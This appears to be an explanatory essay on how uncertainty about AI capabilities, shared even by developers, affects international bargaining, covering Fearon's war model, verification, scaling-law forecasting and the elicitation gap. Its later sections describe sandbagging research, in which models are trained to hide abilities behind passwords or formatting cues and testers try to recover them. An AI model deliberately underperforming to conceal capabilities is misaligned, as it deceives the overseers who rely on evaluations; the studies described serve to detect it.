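# Uncertainty about AI capabilities that the developers themselves share

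## Private information and shared uncertainty in bargaining

Shared uncertainty about AI capabilities is the uncertainty about what AI systems can do that would remain even if every developer and government pooled all their evidence. A capability is anything a system can do under some feasible way of using it, even if no one has yet got it to do so. The companies that train the most advanced models often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and the tests they run after training can miss some of its capabilities.

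This ignorance becomes a political problem when rivals try to make a deal. Two governments might both want to limit some kind of AI development while neither knows what its own systems can do. Could they still agree on terms, and would it help if each let the other inspect its work? Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why bargains fail, but they built it for cases where each side knows its own strength and has reason to lie about it.

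### The bargaining range

The standard model comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon started by asking why two sides fight a war instead of settling. War harms both sides, so both would have done better to agree at the start to whatever settlement the war ends in.

In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory, and A's share is x, between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. The costs of fighting are cA for A and cB for B, measured relative to the value of the prize. War is therefore a costly lottery. To a side that neither likes nor dislikes risk, it is worth the chance of winning minus the cost: p − cA for A, and 1 − p − cB for B.

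So A prefers any share above p − cA to war. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − cB, which means A's share must be below p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − cA and p + cB to war, and this interval is called the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB (less anything that falls outside 0 to 1), so there is room for a deal as long as fighting has some cost. If A is stronger, the range shifts in A's favour but doesn't close.

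In Fearon's illustration, two people can divide $100 if they agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. The fight is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting. The bargaining range runs from $30 to $70, and its $40 width equals their combined cost of fighting.

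The result rests on a few assumptions, which Fearon considers mild. The prize must be divisible, or the parties must be able to make it so through side-payments, taking turns or drawing lots (he notes that mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts). Neither side can prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to an even split, and a dislike of risk widens the bargaining range further. Both sides must also recognise that there is some true probability p, though neither has to know what it is.

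### Why ignorance alone doesn't explain war

Bargaining can fail in this model if the two sides disagree about who would win. If both people in the example feel sure of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. In general, if A estimates its chance of winning at p, B estimates its own at r, and p + r exceeds 1, the range of deals both would accept shrinks. The range vanishes once the excess over 1 is larger than the combined costs as a share of the prize. With Fearon's numbers, the parties can be fairly over-optimistic and still have a deal available. If each rates its chances at 65%, each will accept no less than $45, which $100 can cover. At 75%, each will accept no less than $55, and no deal is possible.

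Fearon considers three ways two rational sides could end up that far apart. Emotion might distort their judgment, as when leaders come to believe their own nationalist rhetoric. The world might be so complicated that competent analysts reach different conclusions from the same facts. Or one side might have private information, meaning it knows a relevant fact that the other doesn't, or has better evidence about it.

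Fearon counts only private information as a fully rational explanation because he relies on a premise from the economist John Harsanyi that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same belief about how likely it is. If their estimates differ, one must know something the other doesn't. Whether real rivals start from the same beliefs is open to dispute, and Fearon himself finds it "entirely plausible" that complexity leads analysts to different estimates. He classes that as bounded rationality, the limits on how well people can reason through a hard problem.

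Private information isn't enough to explain a war either, because the two sides could share it. Each knows that the other has evidence it hasn't seen, so each has reason to doubt its own estimate. If they pooled their evidence, they would reach the same estimate and the bargaining range would reappear. Fearon concludes that the cause of war "cannot be simply lack of information, but whatever it is that prevents its disclosure."

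The two sides don't disclose their private information because each wants a good deal as well as a peaceful one. Fearon shows the effect with a version of the model in which A seizes some share of the prize and B either gives way or fights. If A knows B's costs of fighting, it takes just as much as B will tolerate, and there is no war. If A doesn't know them, it must decide whether to risk war by taking more. In an invented example, the prize is $100, each side has an even chance of winning a fight, and fighting costs A $20 and B either $10 or $40. A can take $60 and be sure that B gives way, or take $90, which B will accept only if its costs are high. Fighting is worth $30 to A on average, so taking $90 has the higher expected payoff whenever A thinks B's costs are more likely to be high than low. If A takes $90 and B's costs are in fact low, there is a war.

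If A asked B about its costs, B would claim to be ready to fight whatever the truth was, so A would learn nothing from the answer. B can make itself more believable by doing something expensive that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops. Fearon points out that such signals tend to work because they create a real risk of war.

He finds the pattern in the July crisis of 1914, when Russia told the German ambassador that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German Secretary of State had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and the warning changed little in Berlin.

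The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 is a closer parallel for AI because the two sides disagreed about military capability. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew what a decade of reform had done for its own army. By sharing this information, Japan might have won concessions over Korea and Manchuria. But Russia had no reason to believe an unsupported claim of strength, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

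The Japanese were the best-informed people in the dispute, and they thought each side had about an even chance of winning the war. If the Russians had seen everything the Japanese saw, they would presumably have been about as uncertain of the outcome, and on Fearon's model a bargain would have been available. The harm came from the gap between the two sides' estimates, not from the uncertainty in the Japanese one.

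Fearon's other main cause of war is the commitment problem, in which both sides know of a deal they prefer to fighting, but at least one would later have reason to break it. For example, a rising state can't credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger, so a declining rival may choose to fight while it still can.

### Verification as a cure for private information

Rivals that can't believe each other's words need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting each other. Verification means the procedures by which one party uses such evidence to check another's claims or compliance. Writers on AI agreements mostly focus on compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules. *Verification for International AI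 Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) treats verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether others comply. The definition used here also covers claims, because a state may have to prove its strength in bargaining before there is any agreement to comply with.

The argument is that private information keeps the parties from finding the bargaining range, that each party has a motive to misstate what it knows, and that trustworthy evidence makes misstatement useless. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021), a formal study of mediation, describes a near-consensus among scholars of international relations that unequal information can lead to war and that mediators help by making miscalculation less likely. In one of its examples, an American mediator, Gates, promised both sides of a crisis that he would use US spy satellites to monitor compliance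 and would share the results.

Several writers have applied this to AI. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on Fearon to ask when artificial general intelligences (AI systems with broadly human abilities or better) would fight each other. He argues that peaceful outcomes become possible if both sides learn exactly how willing the other is to fight. Sometimes being able to prove this information is enough to make everyone reveal it. The strongest party gains by proving its strength, so anyone who stays silent looks weaker than before. The next strongest then has a reason to prove its strength too, and this continues until only the weakest has anything to gain from silence.

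This unravelling can stop when a proof would reveal too much, as was Japan's difficulty in 1904. In Clifton's example, a state wants to prove its chance of winning a war, but doing so would expose a secret military technology. It could offer to disclose the secret if the rival first binds itself not to exploit it and the two then settle the dispute by a costless lottery with the same odds as the war. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) formalizes this for computer agents that can make themselves transparent to one another. Agents that can both disclose conditionally and commit themselves always have an efficient outcome available, but real parties may be unable to do either.

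The nearest equivalent for governments is cryptographic. Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, describes a method by which one country runs an agreed piece of code on its own private data and shows the result to another. The second country can be certain that the right code ran on the right data without seeing the data. The United States and China could use this to check each other's compliance with an AI oversight treaty without revealing their secrets. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, is more doubtful, arguing that every additional measure of assurance may expose something of strategic value and that efforts to limit the exposure leave some uncertainty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that advanced AI systems could use new kinds of transparency and commitment, but cautions that many of the existing results are still theoretical.

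These writers disagree about how much disclosure is possible and what its downsides are, but in this part of their argument they all assume that someone has the information.

### When no party has the fact

Shared uncertainty is uncertainty that remains for every party even after they all pool what they know. If the parties met, were perfectly honest and brought every file, the meeting would clear up the doubts that came from private information and leave only the shared ones.

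Suppose a developer tests its newest model on a set of hacking tasks and the model completes a third of them. The score is private information. A rival would like to have it, the developer may have reasons to inflate it or play it down, and verification could establish the true figure. But the developer may not know whether the same model could complete two thirds of the tasks with better software around it and more computing time. In that case, the rival's inspectors could watch the whole test again and still be as unsure as the developer.

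The split has a mathematical form. Let C be the capability in question and S all the evidence that the parties hold between them. For someone who has seen none of S, the total uncertainty about C, measured as variance, divides into two parts:

Var(C) = Var(E[C | S]) + E[Var(C | S)]

The first term is the part of the uncertainty that seeing the evidence would remove, on average. The second is the part that would remain, which is the shared uncertainty. Perfect disclosure can reduce the first term to zero but has no effect on the second. Only new evidence can reduce the second term, and someone has to produce it.

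Older arms control seldom faced this problem so directly. An inspector looking for the nerve agent sarin asks whether a substance is present, and a government that has been making sarin already knows the answer. Inspection gives the other side that knowledge. For AI, according to AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, the question becomes whether a capability is dangerous, which takes judgment. The judgment is also hard to make. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, warns that even with security and model identification solved, capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

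The essay *freeing thucydides*, which is optimistic about verification, proposes that powerful AI systems could act as enforcers between states, able to "safely receive and verify private information". But it concedes that inspecting a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does, doesn't by itself tell anyone how the model will behave. It argues that an agreement needs only enough verification, and that superhuman AIs would have better ways of getting it. That may be right, but it depends on AIs that don't exist yet.

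So the ordinary case for verification doesn't apply to shared uncertainty, because neither side is lying or hiding a fact. On Fearon's premises, verification may not be needed there. Two rational sides with the same information should have the same estimate of p, however vague the evidence behind it, and the bargaining range requires only that their estimates match. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers this possibility for a war between humans and AI systems. He writes that AI capabilities are notoriously hard to measure, but that they might be hard to measure in the same way for both parties, who could then agree about the odds. He doubts that this would happen, partly because humans and AIs may analyse evidence very differently. Two human governments with similar analysts and methods seem more likely to agree than humans and AIs.

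A deal on AI requires more than an agreed estimate of who would win a war. In Fearon's model, states know what they are dividing and are uncertain only about the war's outcome. Rivals bargaining over a limit on AI may not know what they would give up by accepting it or what harm it would prevent. They might agree to stop at a danger threshold, the level of capability at which serious harm becomes possible or extra safeguards are required. Both could then try in good faith to comply, open every laboratory to the other's inspectors, and still be unable to tell whether either had crossed the threshold.

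## Why a model's abilities are hard to predict before training

Two governments could negotiate a danger threshold more easily if they knew what the next model would be able to do before anyone trained it. Developers want to know this too, because they can't afford to train their largest models several times. They can forecast a model's average error at predicting text very accurately, but they forecast particular abilities much less well.

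### What scaling laws forecast

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a passage. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. Researchers measure the remaining error with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

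Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, more data and larger models. The equations that describe this fall are called scaling laws. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. For GPT-4, a model it released in 2023, OpenAI used this equation:

L(C) = aC^b + c

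Here L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. Researchers find the constants a, b and c by fitting the curve to smaller models. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. If b were −0.05, ten times as much computing power would cut that term by about 11%. The constant c is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

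OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting the curve to models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and the forecast was very close.

### From loss to particular abilities

OpenAI also tried to forecast a more useful measure, how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in a test called HumanEval. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were accurate for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

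But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It couldn't estimate very low success rates, so it used the method only on problems that every smaller model solved at least once in many tries. The method therefore doesn't help predict a dangerous ability that the small models don't have at all.

OpenAI illustrates the difficulty of prediction with a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which the model reads about someone who took a bet and must judge whether it was worth taking, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that good bets win and bad bets lose in all the prompt's worked examples, but in the test question a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. A model that has learned to judge by the outcome therefore gets the test question wrong. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, so anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still.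 GPT-4 reversed the trend, and OpenAI concluded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict."

Loss is an average over every token in the test text, which is part of why it is hard to predict specific abilities from it. Most ordinary text has nothing to do with arithmetic or computer security, so a model could improve a lot at either without much change in its loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly argues that averaging over tokens hides information that would help predict performance on a task.

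The text used to measure loss matters as well. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models that earlier researchers had trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner at CoQA, a question-answering test. When they measured loss on program code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

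Lourie and colleagues examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them, or 39%, scores rose smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up. Even a smooth trend could depend on the details of a test. On the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, one research group's models improved steadily while another's didn't, and the two groups had used different numbers of answer choices.

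The 39% figure comes from one set of models, and a leading developer may have much better data on its own models. Lourie and colleagues also accept that better methods could overcome these problems.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Scores that stay flat and then rise sharply are the most worrying for anyone trying to forecast danger, and researchers disagree about what causes them. Wei and colleagues, who mostly worked at Google, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), when their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models didn't show a similar rise on the same test until 68 billion parameters, so a forecast for one family based on the other's jump would have been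 wrong.

Developers have also misjudged why a model's score failed to improve with size. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, a much larger model, later scored well above chance without the big design changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

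The main objection is that the scoring creates the jump. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. Wei and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six of their tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores looked like guesswork. Lourie and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) later showed that a different scoring method can sometimes remove the jump, but that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found other abilities that remained "stubbornly emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still has a section on whether such abilities really exist.

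Wei and colleagues responded to the objection by pointing out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the lack of partial credit is a less likely explanation. They added that even where loss improves smoothly, researchers can't tell from it how large a model must be before its score rises sharply. The second reply matters more for forecasting danger. An attack on a computer network either works or fails, so a government cares about the all-or-nothing score even if something underneath it has been improving gradually.

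### How small errors grow over a long task

Even when a model improves gradually, its final score can be hard to predict. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one failed step ruins it, and steps fail independently. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^50.

At 90% reliability per step, a model completes a 50-step task 0.5% of the time. At 98%, it completes the task 36% of the time. If a developer forecasts 98% and the true figure is one percentage point lower or higher, the model will complete the task 22% or 61% of the time, respectively. The success rate rises from 10% to 90% as reliability per step goes from 95.5% to 99.8%.

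In real tasks, models can notice and fix some of their mistakes, and one very hard step may matter more than all the others. A developer can also forecast a quantity that changes more gradually than the completion rate. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 by forecasting the average logarithm of its success rate. But this method requires some successes to measure, and a model with a 0.5% completion rate succeeds only about once in 200 attempts.

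### Newer prediction methods

Researchers have improved their forecasts since GPT-4. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested how well scaling laws fitted to smaller models could predict the scores of OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on 30 tasks. A model's score varies between versions saved near the end of training, and the paper hypothesizes that this variation sets a minimum error for any forecast. Scores on some tasks that ask for a short factual answer were easier to predict than the average score over many tasks, so single abilities aren't always harder to predict than averages.

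*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fitted equation with a neural network that learned from the training histories of open models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard type of scaling law, and it also worked on model families that weren't in its training data.

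This is an improvement, but the method needs accuracy scores from earlier points on the curve, so it is less useful for an ability that hasn't appeared yet. An average error of about two points also matters much more for a long task than for a quiz. If per-step reliability in the 50-step example were 96% instead of 98%, the completion rate would drop from 36% to 13%.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

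A more recent example of a rapid rise comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, an account of Anthropic's tests, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company didn't explicitly train the model to find and exploit security flaws, and that these abilities "emerged" from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

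A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack a system) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the crashes they caused from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets.

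These figures compare Mythos Preview with an earlier model, not with a prediction, so they don't show that a forecast failed. Anthropic may have expected a large improvement. Carlini and colleagues write that the same advances that help a model fix flaws also help it exploit them, so a careful forecaster might have predicted that the model would get better at exploiting flaws, even if not by how much. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the model independently, called it a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

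The jump could also come from small gains adding up over a long task. In a later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one. A modest gain at each stage could greatly increase the number of finished attacks, though we can't tell from the published figures whether that happened here.

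Outsiders can tell whether a jump in a model's abilities surprised its developer only if the developer published a forecast beforehand. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various abilities before training large models and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

### Why overall progress looks more regular

Prediction is easier when researchers average over many abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks (standard tests) into an index of general capability, and reports that the index predicts benchmark performance well.

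The best score on the index has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, according to data Epoch AI collected up to September 2026. Thirteen models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and all were within about 2.2 points of the line, or roughly two months of progress. For a model setting a new record on 3 September 2026, Epoch's method gives a central estimate of 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8.

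This is good evidence that AI progress is at least partly predictable. However, the line starts with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend for models without this feature was only 6 points a year. Extending that slower trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, while the best model at that point scored 162.5. In another analysis by Epoch AI, the pace was about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A straight line is a good guide until someone finds a better way to build models, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

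A government also can't tell from an average which abilities are about to improve. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe AI capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems can answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count the objects in a picture. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

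### How well forecasters have done

People who forecast particular benchmarks have a mixed record. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach by the end of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
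|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact. The largest miss was on hacking, where the forecasters underestimated the models. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. An event with a 30% chance isn't very surprising, so this doesn't prove much by itself. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without expert knowledge.

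A panel of experts greatly underestimated how soon AI systems would improve at programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

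As a reader of the post pointed out, the test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two, so they were off by only about three problems. But the model reached in weeks a score they had expected to take five years, and the institute had already found that experts underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

Specialist knowledge doesn't seem to help forecasters much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so its results are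 only weak evidence about AI forecasts. None of these surveys measures how well a developer can forecast its own next model when it can test smaller versions and watch the training run.

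## Why tests of a trained model can miss what it can do

Once a developer has trained a model, it can test the model's abilities instead of forecasting them. The developer gives the model problems and counts how many the model solves. But a low score is hard to interpret, because the model might have done better with different instructions, better software or more time. Researchers call the work of getting a model to show its full ability "elicitation". The "elicitation gap" is the difference between how well a model did on a test and how well it can do.

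Suppose H is the set of all feasible ways of using a model on some task, and s(h) is how often the model succeeds when someone uses it in way h. The model's capability C is its success rate under the best of them:

C = max s(h), for h in H

A tester tries only some of the methods in H. The best success rate among them can't be higher than C, but it can be much lower, because the best method may be one that nobody tried. Apart from luck, an honest score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do on that task. Nobody can calculate the elicitation gap exactly, since that would require knowing C.

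### Choosing tasks and prompts

Testers won't see an ability they never ask a model to use. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science by GPT-6 Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then said that the public model Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both proved one of the results, that nonsofic groups exist, in their ordinary chat interfaces.

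If so, released models already had some of these abilities, but nobody had given them the right problems. The evidence is thin. Alpöge's employer competes with OpenAI, and eWeek points out that his claim still needs a like-for-like public comparison. Anyone repeating the work also already knows which problems an AI can solve, which OpenAI had to find out.

A model's score also depends on the wording of the prompt, in ways that are hard to guess. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested several models with a range of prompts, including some they didn't expect to help, such as Bible verses. Some apparently random prompts raised scores as much as sensible ones did. Different models also responded to different prompts, so the best prompt for one model may not suit another.

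### The software around the model

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It made a very large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many moves players need compared with people.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the benchmark's official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model then had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also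 dropped the oldest part of it.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had trained the model and used both settings in its own products, but still had to investigate to understand the low score.

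A company has an interest in using a harness that raises its model's scores, but the benchmark's own organisers found an even larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores from September 2026 under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

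| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best Standard run cost about $26,000, while the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000. Astra easily beat its best Standard score when it used the better harness with no reasoning effort. Under the Standard harness, it did worse at low reasoning effort than at none.

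ARC Prize reports both results because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so it is fairer for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. But a government that wants to know what Astra can do should look at the model's higher score. Even that score depends on which harnesses people have thought to build, and outsiders sometimes build a better one than the developer did.

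Small losses at each stage of a test can also add up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives the example of a test with nine features, each of which brings out 95% of what it could. If the losses multiply, the test shows 63% of the model's ability. If each feature brings out only 90%, the test shows 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that the features interact in practice and that one can make up for another.

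Readers of published research often can't tell what settings a model was tested with. Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers that tested language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. The median paper also tested a model that scored about 10 points lower on Epoch AI's capability index than the best one available, though the gap was only 3.5 points among papers that gave the date of their tests.

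### The computing budget

Every test has a limit, and a model that fails within it might have succeeded soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered important and difficult. The model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

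Epoch AI tested five models on a benchmark. A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none. When Epoch AI gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, it solved three more. The official benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, so the official limit would have stopped each one before it was finished. Results also depended on luck. Astra solved two of the five problems on every attempt, one on two of four attempts, and the other two on one of three attempts each. If a model succeeds on a third of its attempts, a tester who tries once will miss the ability two times out of three, and one who tries three times will still miss it about 30% of the time.

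Failures do provide some evidence. Astra failed on all 172 attempts that Epoch AI reports for the remaining problems. If its average chance of success per attempt had been 2%, it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing every time. So Astra probably couldn't solve many of these problems with the budgets and setups that Epoch AI tried, but the failures are much weaker evidence about what it could do with ten times the budget.

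Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The list includes solutions by anyone, using any method or budget, so it doesn't measure what Astra could have done.

### Further training and hidden abilities

Sometimes a model has an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out but a little extra training does. Researchers can't normally tell how much ability a test has missed, because they don't know the model's full ability. So they hide an ability on purpose and measure how much of it other methods recover. Usually they train a model to do badly unless its input contains a password, then use its performance with the password as the measure of its full ability. They use these models to study sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true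 capabilities during a test.

Taylor and colleagues, who worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a contest to test whether sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could be detected. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged by imitating a much smaller model. One of the two did badly at hacking challenges when the description of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces, and better when it was indented by two. The other team had to identify the sandbaggers. It read the models' answers, tried different prompts and measured their internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. It was confident that one of the sandbaggers was the only model safe to deploy.

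The second team did better once it could train the models, though it still classified only two of the five correctly. Later analysis found that training on a single correct demonstration of a task recovered the full hidden ability in both sandbaggers. However, training on other tasks didn't reliably expose the model that hid only its hacking ability, so testers would have had to already suspect that ability.

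The training also raised some scores by more than the researchers had hidden. The password raised the second sandbagger's hacking score by 13 percentage points, while training on a single demonstration raised it by about 35. Some of the normal models gained around 10 points on other tests. Either the training taught the models something new or their original scores were too low, and it is hard to tell which. The distinction matters less if an attacker could do the same training, which is feasible for someone who steals a model's weights.

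In more recent experiments, how much a method recovered often depended on how the researchers had hidden the ability. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, edited the model's internal activity without retraining it. They compared the activity of a locked model with and without its password, found the direction in which the two differed, and replaced the locked value with the unlocked one:

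h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv

Here h is a list of numbers that represents the model's internal state, v is a vector of length 1 in the direction that separates locked from unlocked, and t is the unlocked value. The middle term removes the current value along v, and the last term adds the unlocked value.

This method recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden ability on eleven password-locked models. In one model that Le and colleagues examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the edit was more than halfway to the unlocked value, then rose sharply. A tester who made only a third of the edit would have seen almost no improvement and might have concluded that the model had no hidden ability. The method recovered only 44% on one model that another research group released, and it failed on models with circuit-breaking, which diverts the internal activity again each time the model processes text. It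 also needs a few examples of the model performing at its full ability, which testers may not have in a real case.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on two versions of the same Mistral model, one with a password lock and one with circuit-breaking. The table shows the accuracy four of the methods achieved.

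| Method | Password lock | Circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Giving five worked examples | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Retraining all the weights | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| Adding random noise | 15.6% | 0.0% |

Of these methods, showing the model five worked examples did best on the first version but poorly on the second, while retraining showed the opposite pattern. A tester who tried only one of them could easily get a misleadingly low score. Writing the start of the answer for the model worked on both versions, but it reached only 25.4% on a circuit-broken version of a related model. The paper's own method, which alters the model's weights, was more consistent, reaching between 39% and 57% on both versions of each model.

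Researchers created all of these gaps artificially, so the recovery rates may not apply to abilities that developers miss by accident. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals.

### Scoring and cheating

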